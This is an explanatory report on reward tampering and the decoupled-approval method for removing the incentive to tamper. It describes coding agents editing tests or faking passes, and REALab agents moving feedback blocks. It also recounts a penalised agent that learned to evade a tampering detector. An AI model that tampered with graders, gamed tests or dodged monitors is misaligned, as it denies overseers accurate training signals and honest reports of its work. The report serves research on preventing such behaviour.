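# Computing rewards from states an agent's actions cannot have influenced

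## What is reward tampering, and what must the agent be unable to influence?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely. Reward tampering occurs when the agent raises its reward by influencing whatever computes it, instead of doing the task its designers intended. Designers can respond by watching for interference and penalising it. They can also try to compute the reward from something the agent could not have altered. This second approach has taken four main forms: feedback on an action the agent did not take, reward based on what would have happened under some other course of action, tests the agent cannot see, and graders that run where the agent cannot reach them. All four require deciding exactly what the agent must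 be unable to influence. It cannot be the reward itself, as a small example shows.

### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. For example, someone might ask it to fix a program that calculates dates but gets leap years wrong. In one complete attempt, called an episode, the agent reads the code, changes it, tries things out and stops. A grader then turns the result into a reward. In this example, the grader is a set of tests and a short program that runs them and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. In other cases the grader may be a model or a person, and many papers use "verifier" for all of these. The agent's rule for choosing its next action is its policy, and training adjusts the policy towards whatever earned reward in earlier episodes.

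Real training tasks look much like this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, makes them. The team's software takes a change that programmers merged into a public project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its broken state. A script then runs the tests, and its pass or fail result is the reward. Before a task is used, the script must return a fail on the broken project and a pass on the repaired one.

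The agent can earn a reward of 1 by repairing the leap-year code, but also by weakening the tests, changing the settings that decide which tests run, or making the results show a pass that never happened. An automated review of one Qwen model's training episodes flagged 3.69% for changing the tests or their expected outputs, and 8.25% for altering the test settings or the environment in which the tests run. The review used broad criteria. Its example of the first behaviour is an agent that added a new file to the test folder to reproduce a bug, after acknowledging an instruction to leave the tests alone. The flagged episodes passed less often than average, 47% and 41% of the time against 60% overall. The team credits this to its earlier hardening of the environment. But agents may also be more likely to interfere with the tests when they are stuck on a task, and the figures don't show how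 much each explanation accounts for the difference.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, they succeeded on 47 of 89. These counts include tasks whose tests were just too weak, so only some of the successes are tampering in the strict sense.

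### One episode is enough

A policy trained only on the reward of the current episode can still learn to tamper, because it can act before that reward is computed. Suppose the agent edits a test ten minutes into its attempt and the grader runs after thirty. The edit raises the reward for that same attempt, and training then reinforces the steps that led to the higher reward, including the edit. This can start with a single attempt in which the agent happens on the edit, without planning beyond the episode or having any notion that it is tampering.

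Shortening the horizon below a whole episode reduces tampering but does not eliminate it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which an agent is meant to collect apples. The distance between two physical blocks encodes its feedback, so an agent that moves a block changes its own feedback. An agent that learned from ordinary reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. A second agent learned from a supervisor's estimate of how good each action would be in the long run, and maximised that estimate one step at a time. It gathered apples as intended until its route happened to take it right beside a block, which it then picked up.

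The work is from 2020 and the agents were simple, but the logic still applies. David Lindner, who helped develop a more recent method that also optimises one step at a time, conceded the same point on the podcast AXRP (2025), saying that within a single step, an agent can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means. A short horizon removes the incentive for schemes that need several steps, but not for interference that increases reward immediately. In the leap-year task, the reward covers the whole episode, so the agent has the whole episode to prepare.

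### What has to stay out of reach

The reward has to depend on the agent's work. Otherwise, the agent would get the same reward whether it repaired a program or deleted it, and would learn nothing from training. But the agent must be unable to influence the judge, the criteria the judge applies, or the record of facts the judge relies on.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed such situations with causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. A much simplified diagram for the coding agent looks like this:

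```
actions ──► program ──► grader's input ──► reward
   │                           ▲             ▲
   ├───────────────────────────┘             │
   └────────► tests and scoring code ────────┘
```

The top row shows the task. The agent's actions change the program, the program's behaviour determines what the grader receives, and the grader computes the reward from that. The other two routes skip the program. In one, the agent's actions alter the grader's input directly, for instance by planting false test results. In the other, they alter the tests or the scoring code.

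In the diagram, an agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to the reward. A path doesn't guarantee a gain, so the arrow from the actions to the tests doesn't prove that any agent will edit them. A designer who wants to guarantee that the agent has nothing to gain must therefore show that a path is missing, which is hard because a real grader has many parts. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests, the tools that the tests run, the files they read and the reports they produce. Each part that the agent can reach provides a path from its work to its score, and agents have already used every one of them.

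Engineers usually describe the boundary by location. The workspace holds the files, programs and processes that the agent can change during the episode. The deliverable is the part of the agent's work that goes to the grader, which in the example is the repaired source code. Everything else the grader uses ought to come from outside the workspace. Code complicates this because the grader normally has to run the deliverable to judge it. Once the agent's code is running next to the tests, it can interfere with the grading, even though it got there legitimately.

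The diagram leaves out an arrow from the tests back to the agent's actions. An agent can read the tests without influencing them, and it may learn enough to pass them without doing the work. Houlamy and colleagues give the example of a task to add a feature to a small scripting language, so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" yields "ace". An agent that finds "ace" in the test file can write that answer into the program without implementing the feature. Preventing the agent from influencing the criteria and keeping them secret are separate requirements, and a design can meet either one without meeting the other.

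### Altered criteria, false evidence and bad criteria

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds, which correspond to the two lower routes in the diagram. Reward-function tampering changes the rule that converts information into reward. Input tampering feeds false information into the unchanged rule.

Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each moment is

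a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

and the intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. The values a and b are themselves part of the grid, and when the agent stands on one of their squares, that value changes sign. The episode starts with the values the wrong way round, so that rocks pay, and a user standing on the grid will correct them if the agent comes by. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and collect rocks and diamonds alike. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as reward-function tampering, because the designers were relying on the correction to take place. The criteria therefore include the process by which people revise them.

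In the version with input tampering, the values are fixed and the reward depends on the diamonds that appear in the agent's camera view. The agent can add false diamonds to the view, much as if it taped small pictures to the lens, and then walk to the goal area. A hypothetical self-driving car would also be tampering with its input if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving. Some influence over the input is harmless. For example, a robot changes what its camera shows when it turns its head. Influence becomes input tampering when the agent changes the relation between the facts and the observation beyond what the designers allowed for.

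In the leap-year task, rewriting a test so that it expects the wrong date is reward-function tampering, and planting a report of passes that never happened is input tampering. Because tests are files, an engineer can keep a clean copy, restore it before grading and check how it responds to any input. The engineer cannot copy the relation between the world and what a grader observes of it, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that this relation is much harder to query. Restoring the original tests therefore undoes an edit to the criteria, but a false report can still reach the grader.

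Both kinds of tampering differ from meeting a badly written criterion. Suppose the tests check four particular years, and the agent writes code that returns the right answer for those four and nonsense for the rest. The agent has not altered the grader, the tests or the results. The designers wrote a weak test, one that accepts work that does not solve the task. This behaviour is common, and the Qwen Team's review flagged 30% of episodes for fitting the program to the visible tests. Kumar and colleagues distinguish tampering, which violates the assumption that the supervisor's feedback arrives unaltered (security), from a weak test, which violates the assumption that the feedback matches what the supervisor wants (accuracy). Moving a weak test to a locked machine therefore makes it secure but does not make it more accurate.

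In practice, reward tampering can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a poor reward rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments that constrain the agent too little, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the constraints together define the task. For example, if a scoring program awards a pass whenever no test has failed, an agent can pass by stopping the tests from running. The agent has interfered with the evidence, but the rule was also poor. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, closes this gap by changing the rule so that a step earns nothing if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

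### Corruption as a function

To ask whether a learner could simply see through tampering, one needs a precise account of what tampering does to the feedback. The usual mathematical model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one ingredient, a corruption function C. If R(s) is the true reward of state s, the agent observes

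R̃(s) = C(s, R(s)).

In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower, but C may leave the reward unchanged everywhere else. The agent receives only the observed reward R̃, although its designers care only about the true reward R.

The same paper deliberately uses "corruption" broadly, applying it to a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. The agent didn't tamper with anything, but its observed reward still did not match what the designers wanted. The cause of the mismatch makes no difference to a learner that has only the observed reward.

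Three years later Kumar and colleagues generalised the model from rewards to any sort of feedback, under the name of corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state S(t), takes an action, and also submits a query K(t), which is the thing it wants feedback on. The supervisor's true feedback D depends on S(t) and K(t). The learning algorithm receives the observed feedback

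D̃ = c(S(t+1), K(t), D),

and corruption is the difference between D̃ and D. The time indices carry the point. The supervisor judges the situation as it was before the action, but the judgement passes through the world as it is after the action, and by then the action may have damaged the channel. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is always the action just taken, so an action that corrupts feedback corrupts the feedback on itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, observe that a standard algorithm in this position has not malfunctioned. It successfully maximises the signal it receives, which is the true feedback plus whatever corruption its actions bring about.

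### Why some channel has to be clean

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that no learner, however clever, can in general recognize that the shower reward is too good to be true and discount it. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the true reward a policy collects and the true reward of the best policy for that world. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

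A case with two outcomes shows why. Suppose the agent can end the episode with a repaired program or with altered tests, and it observes a reward of 0 for the repair and 1 for the altered tests. In one possible world, the feedback is corrupt and the true rewards are 1 for the repair and 0 for the altered tests. In another, the feedback is accurate and the designers wanted the altered tests, perhaps because the old tests were wrong. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must choose the repair with the same probability p in both. Its regret is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. One of these is at least ½, and the worst possible policy has a regret of 1.

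The general proof builds such a twin for every world. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Given a world with true reward R(s) and corruption C(s, x), define the twin by the true reward 1 − R(s) and the corruption C(s, 1 − x). The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same things in both worlds, and any policy acts the same way in both. If a policy collects a total true reward G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the twin. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could reach in the first world. The highest possible total in the twin is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. The largest value of M − m across all worlds is the greatest regret any policy can suffer, so applying this argument to the world with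 that value proves the theorem.

In principle, then, the robot is no safer avoiding the shower than standing in it, because if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward may be the corrupt one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. The result describes the worst case, and real graders are seldom that bad, but it does rule out an algorithm that works well without any assumptions about the feedback.

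The assumption must also ensure that some uncorrupted feedback carries information about the outcome being judged. The same paper considers worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, the designers have made certain other states safe, and high true rewards are plentiful. Even there, regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe, both for an idealised learner that maximises observed reward and for one that tries to infer the true reward and maximise that. Both fail because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence from elsewhere that the reward is inflated. Knowing that feedback is honest in the laboratory therefore does not help if the laboratory offers no evidence about the shower.

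Designers can look for such a channel in two ways. They can cut the arrows in the diagram so that the agent cannot interfere, as with hidden tests and separate graders. Or they can change what the reward depends on, so that the agent can still interfere but gains nothing by it, as decoupled approval and counterfactual reward try to do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues favour the second approach because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers. An advantage of barriers is that engineers can build them today around existing tests.

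Each design relies on a different assumption. Decoupled approval, which trains only on feedback about an action drawn independently of the one taken, assumes that interference shifts the feedback on every possible action by the same amount. Counterfactual reward assumes that the system can correctly estimate what the reward would have been under a specified course of action that does not interfere with the grader. Hidden tests assume that the agent can neither discover nor guess the particular checks during the episode. Because its official test suites are public, *Multi-step SWE* adds altered versions with expected outputs that the agent has never seen. A separate grader assumes that its isolation holds and that its own components are sound. Houlamy and colleagues list the isolation mechanism, the benchmark's authors and the components of the grading framework as what their grader must trust.

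## How does judging an action the agent did not take remove the reason to tamper?

Decoupled approval asks the supervisor about an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes, so an action that damages the feedback channel cannot raise its own score. The agent can still tamper and distort the supervisor's answer, but the distortion no longer favours tampering over other actions. The method combines two older proposals, approval-directed agents and decoupled reinforcement learning.

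### Two earlier proposals

Uesato and colleagues trace their method to the approval-directed agents that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate most highly, rather than the action that leads to the highest score later. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016) turns this into a procedure. Whenever the system must act, a learning program proposes an action. In 99 cases out of 100, the system carries it out and nobody scores it. In the remaining case, a second program may challenge the proposal, and a human operator then scores it. The system never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored, and asks for a new one instead.

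The learner is therefore rewarded only for proposals that were not carried out, and the effects of carrying out an action cannot change that action's own score. The description of an action could still be used to tamper, because someone has to read it. Christiano worries that merely looking at a proposal could mislead the operator or even compromise the operator's software. An earlier version of the scheme first passed every proposal through a slightly less capable filtering program, but Christiano dropped the filter after realising that the learners might implicitly communicate with it.

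The other proposal, decoupled reinforcement learning, comes from the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues that introduced the robot in the shower. An agent in one state receives a reward reading for another, randomly chosen state, so the robot can get the missing evidence about the shower while it is outside it. Stories, human demonstrations and occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor can all supply such evidence.

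Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that readings taken in at most one of them can be wrong. An ordinary agent can read a room's reward only while in that room. If it reads 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, either reading could be wrong, or neither, so three of the four possible combinations remain open. A decoupled agent can read both rooms' rewards from either room. If it gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower both times, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would mean that readings fail in both rooms. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from enough states to take a reliable majority vote. If at most three states are corrupt, observing from seven is enough.

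Feedback on randomly chosen states is wasteful, however, because the agent may rarely visit most of them. Uesato and colleagues instead kept the feedback on the agent's current state and varied only the action. They compare this with a safer but impractical scheme in which the agent describes its next action, waits for a score, and only then acts, so the score arrives before the action can do any damage. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait by choosing the action to be scored independently of the action the agent takes.

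### The algorithm, line by line

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, uses the example of a personal assistant program to explain the problem. The software occasionally asks the user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file, and trains the assistant on that file. Ordinary training gives the assistant an incentive to rewrite the file.

Decoupled approval starts by changing what the supervisor scores. Approval is a score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account, so training can maximise it one step at a time and ignore all later scores. The algorithm then adjusts the policy by policy gradient, a standard family of methods that change the policy's internal numbers, θ, so that well-scored actions become more likely. Write π(k | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action k in state s. One round of training runs as follows:

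1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw a taken action a from the policy, and independently draw a query action k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a. The world moves to a new state s′, in which the feedback channel may now be damaged.
4. Ask the supervisor about k. The true approval is δ(s, k), and the learner receives the observed approval D̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.
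5. Update the policy: θ ← θ + α · D̃ · ∇ log π(k | s).

In the last line, α sets the size of the step, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make the query action more likely. A high score moves the policy far in that direction. The taken action a does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the update only through s′, the state in which the feedback arrives.

The change to existing software is small. If line 2 drew a single action and used it for both purposes, the algorithm would be the ordinary policy gradient applied to approval. The two actions can be the same. A policy that nearly always chooses the same action will usually draw it twice, which does no harm because the argument depends only on the draws being independent.

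### Why the corruption cancels

The proof needs an assumption about what tampering does. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the question was:

c(s′, k, D) = D + c(s′).

The agent can influence the offset c(s′), which depends on the state of the world after the taken action but not on the query. For example, the agent might be able to press a button that adds ten points to any score.

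Now take the average of the update in line 5 over everything that can happen in state s, leaving out the constant α. It splits into two parts:

E[D̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)].

The left-hand part of the sum is what training would do with honest feedback. In the right-hand part, c(s′) depends on the taken action and the gradient depends on the query action. Because the algorithm drew them independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

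E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero for any policy. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s), so averaging it over the policy gives

Σ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0,

with both sums running over all actions k. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no update can raise all of them together, and a bonus that goes to every query alike pushes the policy nowhere on average.

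The same step fails in ordinary training, where k = a. The offset and the gradient then depend on the same action, and their average product is the gradient of the expected corruption. If the offsets are much larger than the approval scores, corruption determines the result.

This establishes the direction of the average update but doesn't guarantee where training ends up. For a simple policy that mixes two fixed strategies, Uesato and colleagues show that the average update never lowers expected approval. They don't prove that neural networks converge on the best policy in training, but such proofs are usually lacking even when nobody tampers.

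The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering or penalise it for this to work. Shah points out that a supervisor who hears the proposal to rewrite the satisfaction file need only notice that rewriting it does nothing to help the user. Not needing a penalty matters because supervisors are least likely to penalise the forms of tampering that are hardest to anticipate.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) later described decoupling as "a particularly pure version" of feedback on the individual steps of a piece of work, as opposed to feedback on its result. An assistant rated on single actions may still happen to change what its users will want next month, but that change doesn't count towards the score of the action that caused it.

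Feedback on single steps alone does not remove every reason to tamper. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method Lindner discussed on AXRP removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the current approval. For example, the agent may still have reason to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

Decoupling addresses part of the remaining problem. When the rater scores a separately drawn query action instead of the action the agent took, taking an action that sways the rater does not raise that action's score in particular. But if a proposed action looks better than it is, the rater's true approval is mistaken even when nothing has corrupted it, and decoupled training will reinforce the mistake.

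### A worked example

The figures in this example are this report's own calculations, though the starting values match those of a small test case in the appendix to Uesato and colleagues. The agent can work honestly, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0. Whenever the agent actually tampers, the observed feedback for that step rises by 10. Let q be the probability that the policy chooses tampering.

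Ordinary approval training scores only the action the agent took. Work brings 1, tampering brings 0 + 10 = 10, and the agent learns to tamper. Decoupled training can encounter all four combinations of taken and query action. With q = 0.1 they look like this:

| Taken action | Query action | Share of steps | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 81% | 1 |
| work | tampering | 9% | 0 |
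| tampering | work | 9% | 11 |
| tampering | tampering | 1% | 10 |

Queries about work earn an average of 1 + 10q, which is 2 here, while queries about tampering earn 10q, which is 1. Work therefore scores 1 higher for any q, which equals the gap in true approval. Work also gets the highest score in the table, on the steps where the agent tampered while the supervisor was answering a query about work.

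If q is a logistic function of a single parameter θ, the average push towards tampering is q(1 − q) times the difference between the average feedback on tampering and on work. At q = 0.1, ordinary training gives 0.09 × 9 = 0.81, a push towards tampering, while decoupled training gives 0.09 × (−1) = −0.09, a push away from it. The correct push is much weaker because it comes only from the modest difference in true approval.

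The feedback is also noisy. The corruption varies randomly between 0 and 10, independently of the query, which adds a variance of 100q(1 − q). At q = 0.1 the added variance is 9, a standard deviation of 3 against a gap of 1. If the policy were held fixed for N steps and the average feedback on each action compared, the standard error of the difference would be about 10/√N, so it would take around 400 steps to reduce it to half the gap. With a clean channel and a consistent supervisor, one query about each action would be enough. The corruption cancels in expectation, but getting close to that expectation takes many steps, and doubling the bonus to 20 would quadruple the number.

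### Q-learning and the trouble with a changing policy

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the approval each action earns in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The decoupled version draws its taken and query actions independently, and then moves the estimate for the query towards the observed approval:

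Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α D̃.

If every query in a state uses the same step size α, this algorithm can still learn to tamper, even when corruption satisfies the assumption perfectly. The cause is confounding, in which two things are correlated because a third affects both. The two draws are independent at any given moment, but both come from the current policy, which changes during training. Over the whole training run, queries about tampering therefore cluster in the periods when the agent was tampering.

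In the worked example, while tampering has the higher estimate, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, and that estimate settles near 10. The rare queries about work usually come while the agent is tampering, so they return 11, and the estimate for work slowly rises. Eventually it exceeds the estimate for tampering, and the agent switches to work. The corruption then stops, so queries about work, now frequent, return 1, and the estimate for work drops sharply. The agent seldom asks about tampering during this time, so the estimate for tampering stays close to 10 and is soon the higher one again. When Uesato and colleagues simulated the case, tampering had the higher estimate on almost every step.

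Their remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the step size by the probability of the query:

α = α₀ / (M(s) · π(k | s)),

where α₀ is a constant, M(s) counts the visits to the state, and π(k | s) is here the probability with which the algorithm draws k as a query. A query that comes up one time in ten moves its estimate ten times as far as it would if it came up every time. All the estimates for a state then move at the same average rate, and a spell of corrupted feedback lifts them equally. The average change in an estimate becomes

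h₁ · (δ(s, k) − Q(s, k)) + h₂,

where h₁ is positive and both h₁ and h₂ are the same for every action. All the corruption is in h₂, so it drops out when one compares two actions.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, when the estimates are stored in a table rather than a neural network, the differences between them converge to the differences in true approval. The estimates may all be wrong by the same amount, but this doesn't change their order, which is all the agent needs. In 100 runs of the small test case from random starting estimates, the corrected algorithm favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, and the uncorrected algorithm did so in 15.

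The policy-gradient version doesn't need this repair because its update uses ∇ log π(k | s), which already divides ∇π(k | s) by π(k | s). The failure still matters to anyone who adapts these methods, because two actions drawn independently at each step may still be dependent over a training run, and a learner that accumulates old feedback can pick up that dependence.

### When the corruption depends on the question

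Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. In their own motivating example, an assistant makes its user easier to satisfy, either by turning the user into someone who gives high ratings generally or by shifting the user's preferences towards ones that follow simple rules. A general rise in ratings could fit the assumption, but a change in preferences would not, because it raises the score of some actions and lowers that of others.

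How much goes wrong depends on the form of the corruption. The table below continues the author's calculation, with true approval still 1 for work and 0 for tampering. In each row, the corruption occurs only on steps where the agent actually tampers.

| What tampering does to the feedback | Average feedback on work | Average feedback on tampering | Gap in favour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 10 to every score | 1 + 10q | 10q | 1 |
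| replaces every score with a constant z | 1 − q + qz | qz | 1 − q |
| reverses the supervisor's judgement | 1 − q | q | 1 − 2q |
| adds 10 only if the query is also about tampering | 1 | 10q | 1 − 10q |

Overwriting the feedback with a constant is fairly harmless. The size of the constant makes no difference, because work and tampering get the same score even if the file is full of perfect scores. The agent learns nothing on the steps where it tampers, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9 at q = 0.1 and vanishes only when the agent always tampers.

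This calculation is for damage that lasts a single step. A permanent offset would still cancel, but a permanent overwrite would leave the agent with no information about its task from then on. Shah raises the related objection that the experiments with decoupled approval undid all tampering at the end of each episode, and a real system may have no such reset. Not reinforcing the tampering an agent stumbles on while exploring is enough if each act does little harm, but it comes too late if a single act is intolerable, such as rewriting the source code of the reward function. Shah adds that a future system that reasons about its actions in advance may be different, since it might never try tampering if it had nothing to gain.

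Reversed judgement is worse, because corrupted steps now favour tampering over work. When q, the fraction of corrupted steps, is below 0.5, honest steps outnumber corrupted ones and the average still favours work. Above 0.5, the average favours tampering, and each update makes tampering more common. The same algorithm with the same supervisor can therefore train the agent either to work or to tamper, depending on how often it tampered at the start.

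The selective bonus in the last row has the lowest threshold. It adds 10 points when both draws are tampering and nothing to the reward for work, so the gap changes sign once q exceeds 0.1. The threshold falls as the bonus grows. With a bonus of 1,000, the policy would have to tamper less than once in a thousand steps for training to push it away from tampering.

Uesato and colleagues concede this kind of case. They call such actions "self-aggrandizing", meaning that they raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about themselves. The term echoes the "self-aggrandising" states of Everitt and colleagues, such as the shower. An example would be an assistant that persuades its user that this sort of persuasion is good service. The user would then score persuasion more highly and everything else as before. Decoupling gives no exact protection here, because the action taken changes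 how the possible answers compare.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that the agent may still be protected because a self-aggrandizing action rarely earns its bonus in decoupled training. In ordinary training, the action earns the bonus every time the agent takes it, on a fraction q of all steps. In decoupled training, the agent must draw the action twice, once to carry out and once to ask about, which happens on a fraction q² of steps. If q is one in a hundred, that is one step in ten thousand. On almost all the remaining queries about the action, the supervisor gives an honest low score, which makes the action rarer still. Uesato and colleagues think this may explain why decoupled agents seldom sought out tampering in the simulated world REALab, which also violates the assumption. They leave a rigorous version of the argument to future work.

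The calculation above supports the suggestion if corruption is rare enough relative to the size of the possible bonus, which a designer may not know. As a precaution, the learning algorithm can limit all observed scores to a fixed range, say 0 to 1, somewhere the agent cannot reach. If the true approvals are 1 for work and 0 for tampering, tampering can then at worst reverse them, and the threshold rises to 0.5. The limits help much less when the true approvals are close together. If the supervisor's true approval is 0.6 for work and 0.5 for tampering, a corruption that shows 0 for work and 1 for tampering leaves a gap of 0.1 − 1.1q, which changes sign at about q = 0.09. A supervisor who clearly separates good actions from useless ones therefore makes the agent harder to corrupt and quicker to train.

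## Has decoupled approval worked, and what does it ask of the supervisor?

Decoupled approval worked in the 2020 experiments that introduced it. In a simulated world, an agent trained with the better of its two versions tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. But the supervisor in those experiments was a program that already had a good estimate of the value of every action. A human supervisor would have to predict the effects of actions that nobody carries out. There appears to be no published test of the method on language-model agents. The nearest evidence comes from MONA, a 2025 method that also trains agents one step at a time on a supervisor's foresight.

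### The Unlock Door experiments

Uesato and colleagues used REALab, the 3D world in which an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks encodes its feedback. At every step, the software sets that distance by moving one block, and the agent then reads it. An agent that pushes this block corrupts only the next reading, because the software moves the block back into place. Pushing the other block, which the software leaves alone, corrupts every later reading.

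In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent has a fixed time in a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to another room, where a large apple is worth 10 points but ends the episode. The best plan is to gather the small apples first. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the number of points the agent earns, regardless of what the blocks show.

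| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward (bypasses the blocks) | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure reward had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Kumar and colleagues, who built REALab, admit that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to leave the mechanism undisturbed, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The policy-gradient agent trained on ordinary approval exceeded the 6% baseline by 12 percentage points, and decoupling removed all of that excess. The Q-learning agent exceeded it by 20 points, and decoupling removed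 14 of them. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the neural network may have weakened the importance-sampling correction, which is guaranteed to work only when estimates are stored in a table. The correction still helped, since the decoupled agent tampered in 19% of episodes without it.

Much of the fall from 78% came from switching to approval rather than from decoupling. The standard agent also used a form of Q-learning, so the comparable figures are 78% for standard training, 26% for approval and 12% for decoupled approval. Training one step at a time helped by itself, but Uesato and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the benefit depends on how far the opportunities to tamper are from the route to the goal. The approval agents also had better information than the standard agent, which had to work out the long-term value of its actions for itself.

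The results are averages over two training runs per agent, each evaluated over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20% across three runs. The drop in tampering from 18% to 6% is therefore well outside the usual variation. Returns varied by up to about 1, so the rise from 13.4 to 13.7 is within the usual variation.

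A larger limitation is that the approval came from an agent already trained with secure reward. Uesato and colleagues used that agent's value estimates to score the other agents' actions. The approval for an action was its estimated value minus the average for all available actions. The experiment therefore tested whether good judgements could still train an agent that can corrupt the channel delivering them, but not whether anyone could supply such judgements in a task that no agent had yet learned with honest feedback.

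### A detector that the agent learned to evade

Uesato and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of detecting tampering and penalising it. They trained a neural network on labelled episodes to recognise tampering, and used its estimated probability of tampering as a penalty on the standard agent's reward. If the estimate rose above 0.5, the episode ended, so the agent couldn't offset the penalty by tampering more.

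In a test on a standard agent held out from its training data, the detector caught every episode with tampering. Adding it to the agent with secure reward then cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2% and left the return almost unchanged at 14.4.

An agent that learned from the blocks under this penalty still tampered in 84% of episodes and had an average return of 1.2. The ordinary tampering agent moved one block to its target position, but the penalized agent spun between the two blocks and shifted each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The test on the held-out agent was a poor guide to this result because that agent had never had an incentive to avoid detection.

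The evasion also took longer to appear than tampering did in the standard agent. Uesato and colleagues point out that designers who see tampering appear early in training and then disappear may conclude that the penalty has worked, when the agent has learned to evade the detector. The decoupled agents had no penalty and did much better. An agent trained with a penalty is still rewarded for undetected tampering, but Uesato and colleagues would still combine the penalty with decoupling, because decoupling gives an agent no reason to avoid accidental tampering.

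### Judging an action that nobody carried out

The supervisor in REALab was a program that could put a value on any action in any state, which is harder for a person. Suppose a coding agent is repairing the leap-year program and its next command runs the existing tests. The supervisor has to score a separately drawn query action, perhaps a rewrite of the function that handles century years. With ordinary approval, someone could make the change and look at the result before scoring it, but decoupled approval requires the supervisor to predict whether the change would help without anyone making it.

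The right approval score for an action also depends on what the agent would do next. For example, starting an ambitious rewrite may be the best move for an expert but a bad one for an agent that will fail to finish it. In the experiments, the scores approximated the value of each action assuming the agent acted optimally afterward. Uesato and colleagues say the scores should ideally reflect the agent's current policy, but that policy changes during training, and they concede that people may find such feedback unnatural to give.

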